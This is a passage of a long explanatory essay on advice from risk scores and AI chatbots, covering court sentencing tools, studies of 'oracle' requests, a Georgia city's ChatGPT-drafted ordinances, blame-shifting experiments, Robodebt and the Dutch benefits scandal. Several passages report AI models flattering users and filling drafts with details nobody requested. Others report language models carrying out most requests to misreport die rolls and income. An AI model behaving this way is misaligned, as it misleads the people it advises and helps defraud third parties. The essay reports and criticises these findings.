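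The court did set limits. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender could safely stay in the community under supervision. But she may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and she must give other reasons that would justify the sentence without it. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the score
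- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk person
- some studies have asked whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- its developers meant it for decisions by the prison and probation services, not for sentencing

A 2017 note in the Harvard Law Review gave reasons to doubt that the warnings would work. A judge learns from them to be sceptical but not how sceptical, and a judge who doesn't know how the tool works can hardly tell how much a flaw matters. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS. Her colleagues had refused to let the company that made COMPAS file a brief.

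The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy. Almost any offender's file contains something that would support a prison sentence, so a judge swayed by the score can cite that instead. Permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate, because for many offenders the alternative to community supervision is prison. The secrecy may conceal little, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a simple weighted sum.

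### Why judges could ignore the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nearly all the research they reviewed is American, but it covers enough courts and methods that the general result is probably sound. Lenders and Polish job centres also had advisory scores, but those scores often determined the decision.

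Overriding a score is harder or riskier for some officials than for others, which explains part of the difference. A Kentucky judge had to say a few words on the phone, while an American loan officer who made an exception might be creating evidence against the bank. But Polish clerks also only had to give a reason, so this can't be the whole explanation. A clerk has a supervisor and a full waiting room, whereas a judge has legal authority over the decision, long practice in making it, and nobody who routinely counts overrides. Albright cites a study of US immigration officers, who don't have a judge's independence. When their software stopped recommending release, they released half as many people, though the risk predictions had changed at the same time.

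The effect of blame is harder to assess. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, people hear about it, but nobody can prove that a man kept in jail would have behaved well outside. Several Virginia judges described this imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac. It gives judges a reason to ignore recommendations to release, and it fits what happened in Kentucky and Utah. It doesn't fit the judges in the NBER summary, who risked blame by overriding more than half of the recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

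*Roadblock to Reform* blames elections for judges not following the scores, because 29 states elect their trial judges and those judges don't want to look soft on crime. But Virginia's judges, who are appointed by the legislature, diverted only about 40 per cent of the offenders the score recommended for diversion, and Kentucky's elected judges followed their score at about the same rate. Fear of losing the job could still matter in both states, because Virginia's judges need reappointment.

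Many judges may also have thought the scores weren't very informative. Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by how often it ranks a person who went on to offend as riskier than one who didn't. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For six common pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report figures between 64 and 73 per cent. That accuracy is useful across thousands of cases, but a judge can easily dismiss the score in any one of them, especially after just reading about the arrest.

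Stevenson and Doleac doubt that scores can bring about a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. A penalty would probably have worked in Kentucky, but it would also have let a 14-point cut-off, which the state had chosen as a matter of policy, decide money bail for nine defendants in ten.

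## How do people and officials consult AI advisors now, and how do these differ from older devices?

Kentucky law required judges to hear a risk level, but people who consult an AI advisor nearly always do so by choice, and they also choose what to ask. The same chatbot can produce a diagnosis, a draft law and an opinion about someone's partner.

Researchers have only recently begun to count how often people ask an AI to decide for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to leave a job or a partner.

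### Asking an AI to decide

Cheng and colleagues call a request an "oracle" request if it asks the AI to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording. Other requests ask for material that people can use to reach their own conclusion. These invented examples follow their four types of task:

| Task | Oracle request | Request for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Is she angry with me? | How else could I read her message? |
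| Judging right and wrong | Was I rude to my brother? | How might my brother see what I said? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I take the job in Leeds? | What should I think about before I answer them? |
| Writing | Write her an apology from me. | Here is my apology. Can you shorten it? |

A language model sorted the messages into nine categories, and two researchers checked a sample. The researchers agreed with each other and with the model on a little over 70 per cent of those messages, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Many individual labels are therefore debatable, but large differences between categories are probably real.

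In two public collections of chats, more than 90 per cent of the personal questions about beliefs (the first two rows) were oracle requests, compared with around half of the questions about actions. The wording of the questions may exaggerate this contrast, since most people would ask a friend "Is she angry with me?" in the same words and might well ignore the answer.

### What 52 people's chat histories contained

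Public collections of chats over-represent heavy users, so Cheng and colleagues also asked Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters to donate their chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Those 52 had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026.

The share of oracle requests rose over those years. Its correlation with time was 0.80, which measures how steady the rise was, not how large. Requests for a decision or an interpretation became more common, while requests for a set of options became rarer. People may have become more willing to hand over decisions, but the models and the mix of people using them also changed, and the data can't fully separate these causes.

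Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. Random guesses among the eight types would have produced six or seven correct answers. Asking the AI to decide ranked first in the data but fourth in the donors' reports, while asking it to lay out considerations ranked next to last in the data and second in the reports.

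Afterwards, 23 of the donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they would rely on it less as an oracle, though nobody checked whether they did. One donor said they tended to let the AI decide when they were stressed or facing a big decision, and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down.

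### Would people ask a person the same thing?

To find out whether people treat an AI differently from another person, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the AI, compared with 11.1 per cent of messages to the supposed human.

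The supposed human was also an AI. The researchers told the same three models to play a participant, and delayed their replies to make this believable. Both groups therefore used the same underlying models, but a model playing an ordinary stranger may well write less decisive replies than one acting as an assistant. People may have asked it for fewer decisions because of what it wrote rather than because they thought it was human. The habit is not unique to AI, since 51.2 per cent of the people who believed they had a human partner made at least one oracle request, compared with 65.4 per cent of those with the AI.

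The model's manner also seems to have some effect on how people consult it. In a three-week study led by Lujain Ibrahim, 1,015 people talked regularly with a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Cheng and colleagues found in the logs that oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the contrary one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. Flattery alone can't explain the higher rates if contradiction had the same effect. People increasingly asked the flattering chatbot to interpret their lives and the contrary one for verdicts.

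Companies could make their models less oracular. Cheng and colleagues found that models settled a matter for the user less often when the prompt said the user wanted to work it out alone. But 200 people who compared ordinary answers with answers from models retrained to be less oracular preferred the ordinary ones. They favoured the retrained models only when asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on what users like in the moment therefore has little reason to make them less oracular.

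This evidence covers how people ask for advice, but not what they do with it. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people readily follow AI advice, but they did not measure this themselves, or whether following the advice improved anyone's life. They also cite a large analysis of real conversations in which users could give "disempowering" exchanges higher approval ratings. In one kind of disempowering exchange, the AI wrote an entire delicate personal message for the user to send. Users' approval is therefore poor evidence that the advice was good for them.

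### A city manager and his chatbot

Officials use the same chatbots, mostly out of public view. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by the journalist Steven Hsieh, notes that more than 40 per cent of American public employees used AI tools at work in 2025. Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions that had helped write laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent all 1,974 sessions in his free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026.

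Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Spell often does jobs that a bigger city would give to a lawyer or a press officer. At first he mainly used ChatGPT to revise emails. By the spring of 2025 he was consulting it several times almost every working day, according to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation. By then he was using it to produce rules on zoning exceptions, employees' benefits and the city manager's own powers.

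In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow in water pipes. ChatGPT produced a draft, then offered to turn it into a full ordinance, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff and customers. Spell answered "yes" each time. The session took about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the package contained a $25 annual fee, which the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge.

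Two months later, Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland. He gave ChatGPT some rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked for a Kingsland version, which it produced in under a minute. The council passed it 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it. The ordinance allowed large data centres only in light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone.

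The city had also not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell learned this at a meeting with a local environmental group in April. Later that day he asked ChatGPT to reword a follow-up email so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*).

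Spell says a hearing may not have been necessary. He told Hsieh that the AI isn't running the city and that people review every ordinance, but that the city uses a draft as written if it meets the city's needs. He also said that handing off the drudgery freed him to get out and help manage construction projects. That is a real benefit in a city with so few staff. But when Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that you would have to ask GPT. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) adds that no one told the council before it voted that an AI had written the drafts, and that Kingsland has no written policy on using AI.

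Reviewing a draft is harder than reviewing a score. A judge who hears "moderate risk" gets one recommendation, which she can accept or reject. A draft ordinance contains many small decisions, including some that the person who requested it never thought about. Spell had not said how often people should pay the backflow fee, so the model made it annual. The water superintendent could see the mistake, but an annual fee looks normal to a reader without that knowledge. Such a choice can become law without anyone deferring to the model, as long as reviewers don't notice it.

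Spell is only one official, and unusually open, so his habits may not be typical. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a more cautious use in Everett, where an employee uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. Cheng and colleagues would class that as a request for help.

At the other extreme, in 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a whole ordinance about stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he presented it to his colleagues without changing a word or telling them where it came from, and they passed it.

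### Checks that loosen in stages

Before letting an AI prescribe medicine, Utah set out what a person must check, which Kingsland had never done. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the scheme. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

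For the first 100 patients, the AI only advises, because a doctor can stop any prescription. From the 101st patient on, a patient can receive the medicine before anybody has looked at the case, so the AI's answer is binding at least for a while.

A hundred patients are enough to reveal a frequent mistake but not a rare one. If the AI makes a serious error in one prescription in 100, the chance that the first 100 patients include no such error is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Over 500 patients, it falls below 1 per cent. But if the error occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients is still 61 per cent. Starting with acne creams would limit the damage, since a wrong choice there is seldom dangerous.

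### Telling fortunes by chatbot

Some people use chatbots to tell their fortunes. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They also interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. People asked the chatbot about love, jobs, exams and prize draws in video games. Some were anxious about a coming event, while others had seen the posts and tried it because it cost nothing.

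Users also tested it by asking the same question several times or asking different models, as villagers in south-west China go to a second diviner. Agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence, though, because models trained on much the same writing about astrology may agree for that reason alone. Li and colleagues cite research on other users who keep adding details and changing the prompt until they get an answer they like. This is closer to the Yi ritual that a client repeats until a good sign appears.

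Most commenters who took a clear position believed in the readings, often because a reading matched what had already happened to them. But people who comment on posts about AI fortune-telling are not a fair sample. The professional diviners said that chatbots lack the spiritual power that real divination needs. They may believe this, but they also have a business reason to say it, because chatbots compete with them for free.

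Tarot readers draw cards at random and then interpret them, and they mainly use AI to help with the interpreting. For *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 readers who do this. Many turned to a chatbot when a reading confused them or they doubted their own judgment. One often asks for three interpretations and considers whether each might fit, which leaves the choice with her. Another asks specifically about blind spots, because ChatGPT can be "a little bit of a yes man". But nearly all had also asked an AI to do the reading itself, and six raised the worry that using AI would weaken a reader's intuition.

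A few readers also let the AI draw the cards. Prock and colleagues argue that a reading carries weight partly because the reader did not choose the cards, so this may undermine the method. One reader suspected that the chatbot's draws were less random than they seemed, since it was designed to tell people what they wanted to hear.

### Are algorithms a kind of oracle?

Scholars were comparing computers with diviners before people began asking chatbots for advice. They use the term "algorithmic divination" for websites and apps that apply fixed rules to turn a birth date or a question into a reading, without a human interpreter. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's technical sophistication may also lead people to believe that no one with a stake in the answer wrote it, which is a new form of Boyer's ostensive detachment. Several of the tarot readers described AI as a third party with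 no stake in the matter.

Chatbots only partly resemble older devices, because the user helps shape the answer. When the Athenians asked Delphi about the sacred land, they sealed their two options in jars so that nobody could steer the result. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel influences its answer through the details she includes or leaves out. She can then reword the question and ask again without anyone else knowing.

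Cheng and colleagues argue that older oracles helped people more by making them frame a question and notice their own reaction than by answering. They cite experiments in which people's feelings about a coin toss result reflected preferences they had already stated. In their view, an ambiguous answer left the client to interpret it, and they warn that a chatbot's confident, detailed answer removes this task.

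This is a fair description of tossing a coin to find out what you want, and of the debate in Athens over the wooden wall, but it is much less true of other oracles. The Azande took their answer from whether a chicken died or lived, and Nuosu villagers complained about vague diviners. These clients wanted an answer and would probably have welcomed a clearer one.

Whether a chatbot is like an oracle also depends on the question. A model trained on a great deal of medical writing has a plausible way of getting the side effects of a common drug right, so asking about them isn't divination in Hong's sense. Asking whether a former boyfriend will come back is much closer to divination, because the model has only general writing about couples and one person's account. The two answers can sound equally confident, so the user has to know which kind of question she has asked.

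### What is new about AI advisors

The best reason to rely on a chatbot is that its answers contain knowledge, unlike those of a coin or the Zande poison oracle. A points formula summarizes one set of records about one kind of case, while a chatbot draws on most of what people have written about medicine, law or plumbing. This makes it reasonable to follow AI advice in many cases where following an oracle was a mistake.

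But a good record on facts can also win a chatbot trust it hasn't earned. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people who find AI reliable on factual questions expect the same certainty on personal ones. Mambila diviners test a spider by asking it a question with an obvious answer. A chatbot easily passes that kind of test, but passing shows very little about how well it can advise someone on whether to leave a husband.

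AI advisors are also almost free and easier to consult than the older oracles. The Pythia sat on only nine days a year, and a Zande questioner needed poison and chickens. A chatbot is available at any hour, and access is fairer because it is open to people whom the older oracles kept out, including the women and poor young men whom the Azande excluded. But the difficulty of consulting an oracle was useful in one way, because it kept people from asking about everything, and they probably decided small matters such as meals for themselves.

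AI advisors give much more specific answers than most older devices did. This is often an advantage, because people can find and correct the errors in a specific answer. The water superintendent in Kingsland could point to a particular fee, whereas Croesus could not disprove the prophecy that he would destroy a great empire. The danger is that, while a coin settles only the question someone put to it, a chatbot given an incomplete question will commonly fill in details nobody requested and produce a finished plan.

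AI advisors also give reasons, unlike lots or scores. A chatbot's user can ask why, object, and request the best case for the other side, whereas a loan applicant can hardly argue with a bare number. The reasons are less useful for finding out what produced the answer. A recruiter could read a chatbot's account of a candidate's experience without learning that her name had raised her score, as female names did in the résumé experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues. A well-written explanation can therefore make a bad recommendation harder to question than a bare number.

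Chatbots tend to flatter people by agreeing with them, which is almost entirely a change for the worse. Human diviners could also play to their clients, and the Ndembu ones seem to have worked towards verdicts that most people would accept, but the result of a coin toss or a formula doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The Zande oracle, for all its faults, could lead a man to apologise to his neighbour after he was sent a chicken's wing. In contrast, Cheng and other colleagues found in an earlier experiment that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

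A few companies now advise more than a billion people, whereas every Zande householder who could afford it had his own supply of oracle poison, and a bad batch misled only the people who used it. The nearest precedent is the FICO score, which replaced the varied opinions of many credit managers with one number. Suppose 1,000 towns draft the same ordinance, each with a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. If they work separately, about 50 will get it wrong, and they can use the other 950 ordinances to fix it. If they all take their draft from one model, there might be a 95 per cent chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number of errors is the same, but if every town makes the mistake, none can discover it by looking at its neighbours. If the towns write different prompts, the result would fall somewhere in between.

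The supplier can also repair a fault for everyone at once, which no oracle's owner could do, and it can change everyone's advisor just as quickly for other reasons. In April 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT more proactive, it began ending more than half of its replies to Spell with an offer to do more. Three such offers led to Kingsland's backflow rules, with their fee and customer guide.

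## Who answers when the device is wrong?

Nobody in Kingsland seems to have decided that the backflow fee in ChatGPT's draft should be annual, so a resident who asked why would have struggled to find anyone who could answer. German loan applicants had already had much the same difficulty getting their SCHUFA scores explained.

In other cases everyone knows who decided, but that person defends the decision by citing the device. Tasmania's Treasury questioned a company's claims about how many jobs its luxury hotel would create. Other officials said they had deemed the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, Bill Browne recounts in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*. Browne can't see how Copilot is equipped for that kind of analysis. Officials who had checked the figures themselves could at least have shown their working.

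Accountability also fails when the blame lands on someone who had little control over what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured this water directly, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming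 the accident mainly on human error.

The operators made the accident worse, so the headline had some basis. But the plant's designers had left out the gauge, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described many of these problems but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish objects that the public blamed the operators for decisions that others had largely shaped.

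### Passing an unfair choice to a person or a die

Economists have measured how blame shifts when someone delegates a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich divide 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, among groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 each and the other two 1 each. In some games he could pass the choice to B, and in others to a computerized die that everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. One of the other two players could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

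| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it, but could have passed the choice to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A passed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, but could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A used the die, which picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to B cut A's punishment by about 70 per cent, while using the die cut it by about 36 per cent. Players took advantage of this, and 56 per cent of the A players passed the choice to B when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. An A player who delegated to B could expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly himself.

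Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose the losers expect an unfair split 30 per cent of the time before anyone moves, and think that B would choose it 40 per cent of the time. A raises the probability from 30 to 40 per cent by delegating, and B raises it from 40 to 100 by choosing the unfair split. A therefore contributed 10 of the 70 percentage points, or one seventh, and B the rest. This measure predicted the punishments better than measures of how unequal the result was or how unkind each player had been. The losers can't blame a die, which may be why A received more of the punishment when a die made the choice.

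*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a related experiment with a result close to Elish's crumple zone. When the first player delegated to a go-between who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, people punished the go-between more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose directly. They didn't do this when the go-between merely started a random draw. A person seems to need some real choice to attract blame, though very little is enough.

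Nobody in these games had a good reason to delegate, since B knew nothing that A didn't and the die roll was random. A doctor or a benefits office often has a good reason to consult a formula, so the results may not apply to them.

### Telling a machine to cheat

A machine can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for each point they reported over ten rolls of a die. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. When others had to tell a machine what to report for each number, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they picked a set of examples to train it, about half did. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

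A manager could turn the dial towards profit without writing down a lie. He could later say, accurately, that he had never told the machine to cheat, and an investigator looking for such an order would find only the dial's setting.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They asked an AI to cheat on the die rolls about as often as they asked a human, and only slightly more often in a task about declaring income for tax. Humans and AIs differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best) carried out about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Adding a ban on the specific lie to the end of the user's own instructions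 reduced cheating the most.

An employee who refuses an improper order is a check on whoever gave it, and may later be a witness. An obedient machine removes that check, though Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave more evidence than a conversation between two people.

### Does following AI advice reduce the blame?

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra tested this with real money. Some people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish them, and each point spent took three from the person punished.

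Punishers spent an average of 5.41 points on someone who had kept everything without any advice. They spent 4.34, about 20 per cent less, if he had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 if he had ignored advice to be generous. Whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice made no difference to the punishment, although punishers assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (38 on a scale of 100) than to an AI (36).

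Doctors have more to lose. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient whom a dose of chemotherapy had harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The 1,202 American adults in the study imagined they were jurors and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

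| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. German doctors rated the unusual dose 6.07 with the AI's support and 5.31 without it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. For the standard dose, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. An AI recommendation thus seems to protect a doctor a little, and most when she departs from normal practice. But each participant read only a few paragraphs and heard no opposing lawyer challenge the doctor's trust in the AI.

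Doctors don't count on this protection. In the interviews for *It's still 100% on me* (2026), one said their own licence was at risk, "not the AI's". Physicians were unsure how a court would treat an AI recommendation, so they would leave it out of their notes. If many do this, an investigator will find it harder to learn whether the advice contributed to an injury.

Studies of public bodies disagree on whether people assign less blame when a computer is involved. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands. They held a public organization just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff, but less responsible if an outside firm had developed the algorithm. In a similar experiment by Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less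 blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The results may differ because the studies took place in different countries, or because people excuse a computer's errors more readily than its discrimination.

Blame assigned to a machine also has to be reassigned if the machine can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compared how mock jurors divided the fault for an injury before and after the AI was removed as an option. Jurors often moved much of the AI's share to the user and the victim. An injured person could therefore receive less because jurors first blamed the AI.

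### "Following the science"

Leaders can use human experts as cover too, as Boyer argued when he compared politicians who say they are following the science to diviners. He added that science is a process of debate and dissent, so nobody can simply look up the answer.

The experiments only partly support the idea that relying on advice shifts the blame. Advice did reduce punishment in the study by Leib and colleagues, much as obeying a diviner protected Turkana raid leaders, but the reduction was modest and the advice was obviously selfish. Miller and Reeves (2021) tested more directly whether shifting blame helps leaders politically, using survey experiments about crises that a government might have caused. Executives who accepted the blame kept more public support than those who shifted it to others, so leaders who hide behind experts to stay popular may be making a mistake.

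Scientists can also object to how a minister uses their findings, whereas a pattern of cracks can't object to how a chief uses it. If a minister says that the science requires closing schools, an epidemiologist may deny it on the evening news. The comparison with divination works best for questions that evidence can't settle. A study can estimate how much closing schools would slow a virus, but not how much lost schooling that is worth. A minister hides his own decision if he cites the study to answer the second question, but not if he cites it only for what it measured.

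### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

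This could create a debt where none existed, as an example with invented amounts shows. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. Suppose the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 in a fortnight.

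- **Averaged income:** 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- **Supposed overpayment:** 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425 a fortnight
- **Debt:** 13 × 425 = $5,525

She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. The calculation would have been right only if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that this was especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, and had thought at the time that officials couldn't possibly have used it.

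The woman then had to prove that the debt was false. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that people often needed bank statements and payslips going back several years, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. The letters didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and for some periods they didn't include a phone number.

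The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and in 2020 it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement. It also reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

That commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner also criticized the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner's office, two of the bodies meant to protect the public from such failures. In the preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became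 policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

The formula only divided by 26, and it did so correctly. The law supported the recipients, since it tied their benefits to what they had actually earned. Officials and ministers chose to treat an average as proof of a debt and to make people disprove it. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. In Browne's summary, humans decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. That seems right, because staff who had to check payslips before raising each debt would have raised far fewer, and most of the false ones would have been obvious.

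A later public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but taxpayers paid the settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a learning algorithm did some of the damage, but the law did more. The Dutch tax authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and they had to cover the rest themselves. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores without being able to see why the model had picked them.

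A high score led to a check, and the law determined how much a parent had to repay for a mistake. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's reading that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any of the benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €8,000, and a mother can document only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The missing €200 is 2 per cent of the costs, so a proportional repayment would be €160, but under the authority's reading she would have to repay all €8,000.

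Officials made this worse by labelling many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from the usual repayment plans. In some fraud investigations, which didn't need a risk model, they also stopped the benefits of every family that used a suspect childcare agency before establishing whether any particular family had done something wrong.

The model was flawed because it sent more foreign parents into this system. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. But if the developers had removed nationality, the same harsh rule would have ruined a different set of families. If the rule had been proportional, the biased model would still have led to unfair letters, but about fairly small sums.

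A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticized ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each of them at least €30,000. The resignation was a severe sanction in modern politics, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and formed another government. Blame was easier to assign in Athens, where auditors examined each magistrate's own accounts, than in a case involving so many institutions.

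### A person who checks the machine

After failures like these, lawmakers usually ask for a human check. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does so for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or job applications. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to review every decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

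These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that EU lawmakers agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The duties would have covered the Dutch risk model but probably not Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

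Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks human oversight mostly provides a false sense of security. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and made two criticisms. The first is that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems easier to adopt, since an agency can say that a person has the final word and later blame that person, who becomes the crumple zone Elish described.

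The Dutch case supports him because it had human reviewers, and a reviewer who sees a score without reasons can add little except suspicion. Reviewers can also bring their own prejudices. *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) contrasts automation bias with selective adherence, in which officials follow advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold. In one of its Dutch experiments, people did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the benefits scandal did not, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

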